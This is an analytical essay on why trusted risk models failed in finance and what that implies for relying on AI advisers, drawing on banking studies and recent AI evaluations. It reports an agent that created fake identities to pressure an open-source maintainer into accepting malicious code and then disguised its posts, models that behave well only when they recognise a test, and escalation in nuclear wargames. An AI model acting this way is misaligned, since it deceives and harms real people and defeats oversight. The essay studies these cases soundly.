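A bad estimate of correlation cannot alone explain these figures. If each BBB security has a 0.488% chance of default and the correlation ρ is 0.3, the large-pool formula puts the chance that more than half of them default at about 1 in 800,000. Doubling ρ to 0.6 raises it to about 1 in 2,400. Even with perfect correlation, where either all of them default or none do, the chance would be only 1 in 205. No copula, fat-tailed or otherwise, could have made such an outcome probable with that default probability, so the estimate for each security was almost certainly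 much too low as well.

Those estimates came from historical defaults. Subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, and house prices had risen for nearly all of that time, with only one fairly mild recession. The agencies used the data they had, but it contained no year like 2007. This is the fourth step of the argument, that the larger exposure was to conditions in which nobody had tested the model.

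MacKenzie thinks the agencies' assumptions were reasonable at first but became wrong because of how the ratings were used. Specialists who examined the underlying loans carefully had once been the buyers of BBB mortgage tranches. CDO managers, who needed volume and a rating, outbid them and pushed them out of the market. The commission found that CDOs eventually bought nearly all BBB tranches, which gave lenders cash for more subprime loans and less reason to be selective.

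Lenders also came to rely on the few facts that the models used. MacKenzie cites research by Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig on 16.5 million US mortgages. In 1997 a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained 3% of the variation in interest rates, and by 2006 they explained 50%. This fits MacKenzie's account, in which lenders stopped paying attention to anything the models left out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure, though it could also mean only that lenders had become more systematic. If MacKenzie is right, the default rates of earlier borrowers, whom lenders had checked more thoroughly, were a poor guide to how often new borrowers would default.

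## Whether the models caused the risk-taking or excused it

Many investors in pooled mortgage debt believed its AAA ratings, while some of the bankers who created it looked for the riskiest securities that would still be rated AAA. The argument about AI delegates depends on which attitude caused more of the damage. If trust in a model led careful people to take risks they would otherwise have refused, a careful government could make the same mistake with a trusted AI adviser. If firms wanted the risk anyway, and the model only helped them get it past managers and regulators, a government that doesn't want the risk has much less to fear.

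Firms may also have distrusted their own models enough to check them against their rivals' views, and the check may have failed because they had all missed the same thing.

### Belief and appetite

Firms kept the assets that ruined them, which is the best evidence that they believed their models. UBS would hardly have put AAA mortgage securities in its emergency reserve if it had thought they were dangerous. Its supervisor also found no sign that managers had knowingly gambled for bonuses. Experiments on risk-taking also support the view that firms believed their models. *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance* (Beunza and Stark, 2009) cites studies in which people took more risk as their results improved, even though the odds had not changed. Those experiments did not involve models, but several years of accurate risk figures could plausibly have the same effect on a risk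 committee.

According to the excuse account, people wanted the risk because they were paid to take it. Suppose a position earns $20 million in most years but loses $500 million about once in twenty. Over twenty years it earns $380 million and loses $500 million, so the bank should avoid it. A trader who gets 10% of each year's profit and pays nothing back after a loss can expect $38 million in bonuses. He needs a risk measure that leaves out the bad year, but he doesn't need to believe it. A bank's owners can have a similar incentive. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) note in *The limits of model-based regulation* that deposit insurance, central bank support and implicit bailout guarantees encourage banks to take more risk than is good for society. JPMorgan's change of model in 2012, when its traders were already over their limit, fits this account well.

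Keeping the bad assets is weaker evidence of belief than it first appears, because the trader in the example would also want his bank to keep the position.

Both accounts lead to low risk estimates and large positions, but they imply different interest rates when a bank uses its own judgement to set them. A bank that believes a borrower is safe should charge a low rate, while one that has understated the risk to save capital should still charge for the risk it really expects.

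### What German banks reported and what they charged

Behn and colleagues could compare the two. Under the older rules, a German bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, however sound the company was. From 2007 the Basel II accord let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. For the median borrower, with an estimated probability of 0.38%, the requirement was €5.19 per €100.

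The study covers 1,603 banks, using a central bank register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 banks adopted the model-based rules, but these were the largest and made about half the loans. They had to move their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, because the supervisor approved each set of models separately. So for several years, the same bank was estimating default probabilities for some loans where the estimate determined its capital requirement and for others where it did not yet do so. If a company borrowed from two of these banks, its loan might be under the new rules at one and the old rules at the other, although both banks were estimating the same company's probability of default.

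Behn and colleagues found that risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where those estimates determined the bank's capital requirement. Correcting an error of that size for the median borrower would raise the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The table compares the 45 banks' loans under the two sets of rules between 2008 and 2012.

| | Old rules | Model-based rules |
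|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

On average, then, banks charged more for the loans that they reported as safer. The interest figures are less reliable than the others because the register does not record interest rates. Behn and colleagues inferred the rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. But the difference remained when they compared loans to the same company in the same period.

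The errors were also largest where they saved the most capital. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in a low estimate reduces required capital more than the same cut in a high one. In the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the chance of default at 0.06% on average, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. Behn and colleagues calculate that if banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they were required to hold.

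Honest error could explain some of the underestimation. Suppose five banks estimate a company's chance of default honestly but with some error. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the estimates attached to actual loans are too low on average. Two of the findings fit this explanation. The underestimation was worse, by about 0.8 to 1 percentage point, for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. And banks did not significantly cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Behn and colleagues accept that honest optimism may have played a part, but it does not explain why these banks charged high interest rates, since a bank that won a loan through honest optimism should have charged a low rate.

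The study also measures the third step of the argument, in which users respond to lower measured risk by increasing their exposure. Banks that adopted the model-based rules increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. Within the adopting banks, loans under the new rules grew about 8% more than loans not yet moved to them. The average capital requirement on the model-based loans was about a fifth lower, which would have allowed roughly a quarter more lending for the same capital, so the banks used about a third of that room. Lower measured risk did increase exposure, but it did so by making loans cheaper to fund, which did not require persuading bankers that the loans were safe.

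### Fifteen banks estimating the same loans

American evidence comes from syndicated loans, in which several banks each own a share. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential data that US regulators collected from 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013, covering 14,870 loan facilities. They compared each bank's estimate of the borrower's probability of default with the median estimate among the banks that reported on the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

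Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's main regulatory capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate was about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.70%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital could reach a full percentage point.

Plosser and Santos tested whether some banks hold little capital and make low risk estimates because they sincerely think the danger is small. Comparing each bank with itself over time, they found that its estimates still fell when its capital ratio did, which a permanently optimistic culture would not explain. The link with capital was also stronger for private companies, about which there is less public information to check a bank's estimates against, and for loans that made up a large part of the bank's portfolio.

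They also looked at loan prices. A bank that sincerely believed its optimistic estimates should use them to set interest rates, but the estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the variation in the rates they charged than other banks' estimates did. Like the German interest rates, this suggests that the banks were setting rates using information they had left out of their reports.

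The comparison is with other banks' estimates, not actual defaults, so it can't establish which banks were right. Some of the 15 were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their official capital. Nor was every low estimate necessarily strategic, since honest modellers evidently disagree a good deal. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) examined nine large US banks and found wide disagreement about the same loans, but only a few banks whose default estimates were systematically high or low.

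Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng looked for under-reporting in banks' trading books rather than their loans by examining how often losses exceeded value-at-risk. Behn and colleagues cite that work as confirming their own result in a different setting.

This evidence is good support for the view that models excused risk-taking where a bank reports an estimate to someone else and gains if it is low. It is less informative about people who use a model to guide their own decisions. LTCM's partners had no regulator to satisfy with their risk figures, and they raised the inputs when they could have lowered them. No comparable study measures how much smaller a fund's positions would have been if its partners had trusted their model less.

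### Honest buyers and careless lenders

Both accounts can be true of the same loan. Rajan, Seru and Vig studied why default models for US mortgages fail when lenders sell their loans. A lender that sells its loans gains little from asking about things that no model includes, such as job security.

Suppose that, among borrowers with a given credit score, 80% have secure jobs and default 2% of the time, and 20% have insecure jobs and default 22% of the time. A careful lender turns away the second group, so a model fitted to that lender's loans will put the default rate at 2%. If lenders then stop asking about jobs, the rate for the same credit score rises to 6%. The model's estimate is now too low, even though its data and arithmetic were correct, because lenders have changed which borrowers they accept.

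An investor who relied on the model would have been sincerely mistaken, while the lender was exploiting what the model left out. Behn and colleagues cite the work as evidence that risk depends on the behaviour of the people involved and can change over time, which makes it very hard for a regulator to track. Investors' trust contributed to the harm, because careless lending would have been unprofitable if they had refused to rely on the recorded facts alone. They could contribute without wanting more risk, by continuing to trust a figure after other people had learned what it left out.

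### Cautious traders with the same blind spot

The cross-checking account comes from a study of a trading room. Beunza and Stark (2012), in *From dissonance to resonance*, made more than sixty visits to a large investment bank in Manhattan between 1999 and 2003. They concentrated on a desk that bet on whether announced mergers would go through. In an announced merger, the shares of the company being bought usually trade a little below the value of the offer, because the deal may still collapse. If the shares stood at $40 before the announcement, the offer is worth $50 and the price is now $49, then

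implied probability of completion = (49 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 90%

This calculation assumes the shares would fall back to $40 if the deal failed. Traders use it to learn what their competitors think. They first form their own estimate from past mergers, company documents and a database, then compare it with the probability implied by the price.

One morning in March 2003, the traders were considering another company's planned purchase of Whitman Education, which ran vocational colleges. They thought the merger would succeed and bought some shares, but the gap between the companies' prices stayed at about 10%, which implied that others were less sure. The senior trader, whom Beunza and Stark call Max, asked, "Are we missing something?" His team searched news databases and found no new obstacle, then phoned a broker, who said no other professional arbitrageur seemed to be trading the deal. They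 concluded that their rivals had overlooked it and bought more. The merger went through that July and earned them an annualised return of 17%.

The traders had looked harder when they disagreed with the market, but in the planned merger of General Electric and Honeywell they agreed with it and looked less hard. The European Commission had never blocked a merger that the American authorities had approved, so arbitrageurs gave little weight to European objections. Press coverage of those objections rose sharply in late February 2001, but the gap between the two companies' prices barely moved. When the Commission announced its opposition in June, Honeywell's shares fell by more than 10%. Professional arbitrageurs lost about $2.8 billion, and Max's desk lost $6 million.

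Beunza and Stark argue that the narrow gap reassured each firm that its own estimate was right, and that this led firms to increase their positions. Each firm was cautious in that it had compared its model with outside opinion. But that opinion came from people with similar databases and the same history, whose prices reflected their own reassurance.

Some invented numbers show how much false confidence this can produce. Suppose one merger in ten has a fatal obstacle, and a desk that looks for it misses it 20% of the time. If a desk finds nothing, the chance that an obstacle exists falls to 1 in 46. If four rivals also find nothing and all the searches are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 28,000. But if all five desks use the same kind of database and miss the same obstacles, the rivals' agreement adds no information and the chance is still 1 in 46. A desk that wrongly assumes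 the searches are independent will think its bet is about 600 times safer than it is.

The evidence that this happened in the Honeywell case is thin. Beunza and Stark were not in the trading room at the time and reconstructed the episode mainly from interviews with Max and his manager. The manager said that "everyone's database lacked a field" for European regulatory denial, and that he had encouraged Max to take a position of six million instead of four. If those figures are dollars at risk, as the size of the loss suggests, the extra confidence added $2 million to a loss that would otherwise have been $4 million.

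However, in the passage Beunza and Stark quote, the manager attributes his confidence to the desk's own database and doesn't mention rivals' prices, which fits the belief account just as well. Max did agree that he used implied probabilities as a daily "reality check" and that prices were both a cause and an effect of confidence. His comments make the mechanism credible, but they don't show how much of the $2.8 billion it explains.

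The mechanism does differ from the one that drew other firms into LTCM's trades. Those firms copied a successful rival, whereas the merger traders prided themselves on reaching their own conclusions. Max even refused to sit near the bank's sales staff in case their enthusiasm influenced him.

### Crises before risk models

A sceptic can point out that finance produced terrible crises long before anybody calculated value-at-risk. American investors bought shares with borrowed money before the crash of 1929, and thousands of US banks failed in the early 1930s. Bank runs can also happen without a risk model. Beunza and Stark recall the sociologist Robert K. Merton's analysis of a run in which depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

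Merger arbitrage provides another example, because arbitrageurs could evidently all be wrong together without the modern method of checking. Until the late 1980s they relied mainly on rumours and personal contacts. Beunza and Stark reproduce a list, from research by Officer, of the worst merger failures for arbitrageurs. Two are from November 1986, when bids for Gillette and Goodyear collapsed. Arbitrageurs held a quarter of each company's shares and lost about $286 million on Gillette and $145 million on Goodyear, in 2004 dollars.

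The objection shows that crises can happen without models, but models could still make a crisis larger or more likely, since a disaster can have several sufficient causes. The German study comes closest to an answer because it compares loans within the same banks with and without the model-based rules. Its estimate of 8% more lending is far too small to explain leverage of 25 to 1. But that estimate is an average for ordinary company loans, and UBS's limits allowed a $50 billion position that its risk measures hardly registered. Models may increase risk-taking only slightly in most portfolios but greatly in the few positions whose risk they measure worst.

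In older crises, people also took reassurance from other sources, such as a long rise in prices or a banker's reputation. If those sources can do the same harm as risk models, the financial precedent is about trusted advice in general. An AI adviser would then be more dangerous than a human one only if people trusted it more, or if many of them relied on similar systems at once.

### What follows for a principal with a trusted adviser

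If the belief account is right, even a principal with no appetite for risk is in danger. A government might accept more exposure because its adviser had been right for years, yet sincerely believe it was as cautious as ever. A low estimate of the danger would embolden a government that already wanted a confrontation, but a high estimate from the same adviser might restrain it. The evidence for this account comes from case histories and from experiments that did not involve models, so a cautious government has reason to worry but cannot tell from this evidence how much.

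If the excuse account is right, a good adviser would help a cautious government but change little else. A government that wanted the confrontation would look for an adviser, or a way of putting the question, that produced a low estimate of the risk, and would use the adviser's record to persuade its legislature and allies. A more accurate adviser would not solve the problem if the government could choose another. The government's other actions might reveal what it believed, as interest rates did for the German banks. A government that publicly cited a low risk of war while moving its diplomats' families out of the region would probably not believe its own figure. The excuse account is supported by the best measurements, but they come from banks that held less capital by reporting low risk.

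Under the cross-checking account, caution can lead to trouble. A government that did not want risk would be the most likely to ask a second adviser, but if both advisers had learned from the same history, their agreement would make it more confident without making it safer. A government that wanted risk might not check, or might check only to have something to quote. The merger traders' experience suggests a partial defence, which is to search as hard for a missing obstacle when the advisers agree as when they disagree. Max's desk searched hard for one in Whitman, where the price worried it, but took a larger position in Honeywell, where the price did not.

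## Why a good record in ordinary conditions says little about rare ones

Searching for a missing obstacle, as Max's desk did over Whitman, can check one piece of advice. Most principals rely instead on the adviser's track record, which is easier. That record does contain information about future failures, and a short calculation shows how much.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that each of n trials has the same chance p of failure, and that no trial affects another. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

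(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a record of n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time, so a clean record lets one reject higher rates with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05 (2.996), rounded. Fifty clean trials rule out a failure rate above about 6%, and 300 rule out one above 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 120 years for a trader who gets one trial per trading day. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

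A bank can backtest its VaR in a reasonable time because the losses it checks for should occur two or three times a year, but it cannot check its chance of ruin that way.

Now take a strategy that gains 1 with a probability of 99% and loses 150 with a probability of 1%. Its average result per period is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51

so anyone who follows it for long enough will lose money. But the chance of getting through 50 periods without a loss is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The typical follower therefore has 50 gains in a row, a profit of 50 and no volatility at all. LTCM's low volatility before 1998 was weak evidence of safety for the same reason, since nearly four years without a ruinous month rule out only a chance of ruin above about 6% a month.

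The strategy would be profitable if the chance of the loss were below 1 in 151. By the rule of three, a follower would need about 450 periods without a loss to establish that, nine times as many as the typical follower has. This also assumes the follower knows the loss would be 150, which the follower can't learn from a record with no losses.

A principal who starts out suspicious should stay suspicious for a long time. Suppose half the strategies on offer are of this kind and the other half gain 1 every period with no hidden danger. After 50 periods without a loss, the chance that a given strategy is the dangerous kind has fallen only from 50% to 38%, and it takes about 300 such periods to bring it down to 5%. If the principal doubles the stake after the fiftieth gain, the first loss costs 300, six times the profit from the first 50 periods.

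### When the trials are the wrong ones

The rule of three applies only to the conditions in which the trials took place. Suppose a warning system makes one judgement a day. It is never wrong on ordinary days but is wrong half the time during a crisis, and one day in a thousand is a crisis. A test on 30,000 days drawn at random from all of history would include about 30 crisis days and produce about 15 errors. If all 30,000 days came from quiet years, there would be no errors, and the rule would put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That bound is correct for quiet years but not for crises, when the government most needs the system and half its judgements are wrong.

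A large sample can also contain less evidence than its size suggests. Thirty thousand judgements made in one calm year all share that year's conditions, so for predicting how a system will perform in a crisis, they are closer to one trial than to 30,000. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than half of all crises, it must get through five in a row without failing. At the rate of one crisis year in 43 mentioned earlier, a single country would take about 215 years to have five crises.

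Pooling data from many countries shortens the wait for enough crises to study, but those crises may not be comparable. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the same three weaknesses lie behind every financial crisis: heavy borrowing, the rush to protect oneself in a panic, and a system too opaque for anyone to know whom to trust. The details of each crisis are still unique. The authorities learned only after the 2008 crisis that they should have been watching how banks packaged subprime mortgages. A model trained on earlier crises would probably have learned something about leverage but little about mortgage tranches.

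Relying on a system can also change the conditions it was tested in. Danielsson and Uthemann base this point on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1974 remark that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The mortgage lenders who stopped asking about job security are an example. In a conflict, the people responding to the system may be hostile. A rival that learns a government's warning system gives little weight to small troop movements will move its troops in small numbers.

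An opponent can also choose when to attack. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on AI and the financial system, discusses cyber attacks on banks and payment systems. Institutions contain most of these attacks, and each success confirms that they can manage attacks of that size. But an attack that is a costly nuisance on a calm day can deepen a panic during a bank run, when a missing payment looks like a sign of insolvency. Market stress is easy to observe, so a patient state attacker can wait for it or try to create it. The authorities may therefore handle an attack many times in calm markets and still be surprised when the same attack comes during a crisis. The rule of three assumes that trials arrive by chance, but here the attacker chooses when they happen.

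### An unplanned attack during a government test

These reasons to distrust a record are general, and it takes experiments to find out whether current AI systems behave differently in unusual conditions. One of the clearest cases came from an experiment that went wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each AI agent had to break into a simulated network and complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

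In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

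The test conditions were unusual. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions implied there was no solution within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the agents' behaviour, because some behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. It has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

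Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of the 43 runs in which AISI used it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. If that 1 in 35 were the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a tester who ran it ten times would have a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But these fractions are poor estimates of a failure rate. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. AISI also did not run the same exercise under ordinary settings, so the incident shows that unusual conditions can produce behaviour the testers had not foreseen, but not how much of that behaviour the conditions caused.

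AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It now says that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. A careful organisation whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour had kept relying on a judgement that was sound for earlier models but not for newer ones. This matches the second and fourth steps of the argument from finance, but not the third, because the earlier models' good conduct had not led AISI to increase its exposure. The exposure stayed the same while the models became more capable.

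### Tests that a model can recognise

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) warns that models' answers about hypothetical situations may be especially unreliable when the models can detect an artificial test, and cites 2025 work on the subject by Needham and colleagues.

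Some invented numbers show how much this could distort a record. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Testers will see a failure about once in 2,000 trials. If they run 1,000, they have a 61% chance of seeing none, in which case they would conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The true rate in use is more than three times that. More tests of the same kind would not correct the error, because the estimate would settle at 0.05%.

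A test can also make agents look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary work. AISI can't say when its agents reasoned as if their targets were real and when as if they were part of a fictional exercise, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agents thought the maintainers were characters in a simulation, the test may have had this effect. That would be only partly reassuring, since the maintainers were real people.

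### Nuclear crises with and without deadlines

Changing a single condition can make a restrained model behave very differently. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale hidden from the models, where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 full strategic war. Of the 21 games, 12 had an explicit deadline and 9 did not.

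GPT-5.2 changed the most between the two kinds of game.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 17% | 100% |
| Games won against the other two models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

A government that had tried GPT-5.2 only in unhurried planning exercises would have considered it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Real crises often have deadlines.

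The other models made a similar mistake during the games. They forecast each other's next move every turn, and their forecasts were usually reasonable. In games without deadlines, Claude's were off by an average of 85 points on the scale. But when Claude underestimated an opponent, the average error was 172 points. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 had a long history of restraint and sometimes did much less than it threatened. On turn 19, with the deadline close, it chose a large nuclear campaign. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack that turn, citing the gaps between what GPT-5.2 said and what it did. In another game, GPT-5.2 failed to follow through on a nuclear threat, and Claude wrote that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won.

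Payne's experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about deadlines. He built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change. He thinks this unlikely to explain shifts so large, because each model's general style was consistent across scenarios. The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have landed in the deadline games about 3% of the time. GPT-5.2 also never deliberately chose full strategic war. It reached that level twice, both times because random accidents in the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one.

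The three models did not all respond to deadlines in the same way. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline, while GPT-5.2's behavior changed, so a government could not have predicted either model's response from the other's. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne also held language fixed, running every game in English, and raises the question of whether the cultural associations of another language might strengthen a model's restraint.

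### Whether a model's attitude to risk carries over

Testing every condition would matter less if each model had a stable attitude to risk that testers could measure once and rely on. Two 2026 papers seem to disagree about whether models have one. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models three simulated jobs: steering a drone through wind and obstacles, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and allocating investments. In each job, the model rated the danger and then chose an action on a scale from cautious to bold.

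Within each job, the models usually chose the same action when they rated the danger similarly. Grok 4 did so least often, 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so almost always. Five of the six models also kept the same order from boldest to most cautious in all three jobs. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two jobs.

The agreement among the five is perfect only because the model that disrupted it was left out. With all six included, the ranking in the drone task had no statistically significant relation to the other rankings. Even a stable ranking is of limited use to a principal, because a model could remain the most cautious of six while all of them became reckless. Sun and colleagues also found that how strongly a model's choices responded to rising danger varied from job to job, which may matter more to someone relying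 on a model in a crisis.

Mikaelson and colleagues used a simpler measure. They offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble, then varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. If the gamble pays either 0 or 20 tokens, a risk-neutral model switches at 10, while a cautious model accepts a sure 8. They first used abstract tokens, in what they call a sandbox, then realistic stories about, for example, medicine, crops, pension funds or an AI system's own freedom to act.

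The sandbox was a poor guide to how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 behaved in realistic stories. The model stayed close to the baseline predicted from the numbers alone in all eight versions of the token game, but it was more cautious than that baseline in nine of 13 realistic stories. Sandbox results carried over well for most other recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each departed from their baseline in only one situation, the investment of a pension fund, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none. So this study does not show that sandbox tests in general fail to predict behaviour elsewhere.

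The size of the stakes had a wider effect. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty when it was worth $10 million. For Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. A test with small sums would have misjudged how these models behaved with large ones, though only by underestimating their caution.

The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both find that models behave consistently when the task stays the same, and that at least one model behaves differently when the task changes. Neither tested a small chance of disaster, the kind of risk that ruined LTCM. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their even bets leave this out, and that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

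They think many newer models are consistent because the models calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one, however the choice is described. This is also a reason for concern, because the rule is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. For example, the strategy that gains 1 or loses 150 has a 1% chance of the loss. If an adviser estimates that chance at 0.5%, the average payoff appears to be about +0.25, and the adviser will recommend the strategy every time, even though it actually loses about 0.51 on average.

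A model's record may not even apply to its next version. Opus 5 refused none of the 17,750 requests it received in the study, so by the rule of three its refusal rate on such requests was below about 1 in 5,900. When Mikaelson and colleagues gave the same prompts to its successor, Opus 5.5, 33% of requests were refused in the stories about human affairs and 70% in those about AI. In one story the rate was 89% when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. A refusal is a mild failure compared with a bad war plan, and a safety filter around the model may have caused the refusals. But a principal who had relied on the predecessor's 17,750 answers to predict how the new version would behave would have been badly misled.

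### How trust carries over from routine tasks

None of these experiments measured what people do with an AI system's record, but Danielsson and his co-authors address this for finance. Danielsson and Uthemann explain that AI tends to do well at the routine work that first earns its users' trust, such as checking compliance and detecting fraud, because data are plentiful, the rules change slowly and mistakes cost little. Financial crises, by contrast, are rare, and a mistake in preventing or managing one can cost trillions of dollars. Officials also may not know exactly what they are trying to achieve until the crisis is under way and politicians have become involved.

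A crisis also changes what financial institutions want. Danielsson describes them as pursuing profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. On that day, a bank that would normally buy a bond because it looks cheap will sell it to raise cash. An AI system trained on the other 999 days has learned from institutions with a different aim, so more data from ordinary days would make it more confident in a pattern that fails in a crisis. Danielsson had earlier made a similar distinction in *Blame the models* (2008), where he considered statistical risk models useful for frequent small events but not for those that threaten the whole system.

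Bankers use the term "wrong-way risk" for protection that is most likely to fail when they need it, like UBS's cover from bond insurers. Danielsson applies the term to AI because trust in it grows with its performance in normal times, while its reliability is lowest when the stakes are highest. If regulators adopt the same few systems as the banks, they will have the same blind spots.

Trusting a system with routine work and nothing else is difficult for two reasons. First, the system will usually produce an answer whether or not the work is routine. Danielsson observes in *When risk models hallucinate* that chatbots always provide answers, even on subjects about which they have little or no knowledge, and that this matters only if the answers sound credible. A long run of correct answers on other subjects makes them sound credible. Second, the early signals of a crisis are noisy, and a user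 who plans to take back control in abnormal conditions must first recognize them, perhaps with help from the same system.

This account is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives and data. Danielsson and his co-authors do not compare how much authority users gave to AI systems with different records. The account also doesn't imply that AI will behave badly in a crisis. Danielsson notes that if AI systems managing banks' cash decide a shock is not too serious, they will hold their positions or even buy, which steadies the market. Their record on ordinary days gives little indication of whether they will do this in a crisis.

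### Testing on simulated extremes

One large advantage of AI over a market is that people can test it on disasters that have not happened. Nobody could rerun August 1998 to see whether LTCM would have survived with half the leverage. But anyone with access to an AI model can copy it, put it through a thousand invented crises and change one detail at a time. Payne's games did this on a small scale and revealed conduct by GPT-5.2 that would not have appeared in games without deadlines.

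Testers can also do better than counting failures. The rule of three requires many trials because each trial yields only a pass or a fail, so a near miss counts the same as a comfortable success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to use the near misses. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has some probability, however small, of producing a harmful answer. The researchers measured this probability by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful text. They then looked at how the highest probability among the queries grew as the number of queries increased.

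The pattern was fairly regular. If the worst query's probability of producing a harmful answer is written as 1 in 10ᵏ, k shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of queries rises tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer (k = 6) and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (k = 4), the next values of k should be about 2.7 and 1.8. The chance would then be about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer could predict this danger even if all of the first 1,000 queries had received harmless answers.

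Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this method on the company's Claude models with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, and about a third were too low. The method also predicted reasonably well whether different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers, though only on multiple-choice questions.

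This is progress for a principal worried about rare failures, but it doesn't solve the problem of the wrong sample, because Jones and colleagues drew the small set of queries and the large one from the same source. They say that they did not study what happens when the queries in use differ from those in the test, and that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The method can therefore use ordinary requests to estimate how often a rare failure will occur among a million similar ones, but not to estimate what will happen in a war.

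Simulating a rare event, such as a war, helps only if the simulation's designers include the conditions that matter. Long-Term Capital Management's stress tests left out a mass sale by the fund's imitators. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access but did not expect them to use it against members of the public.

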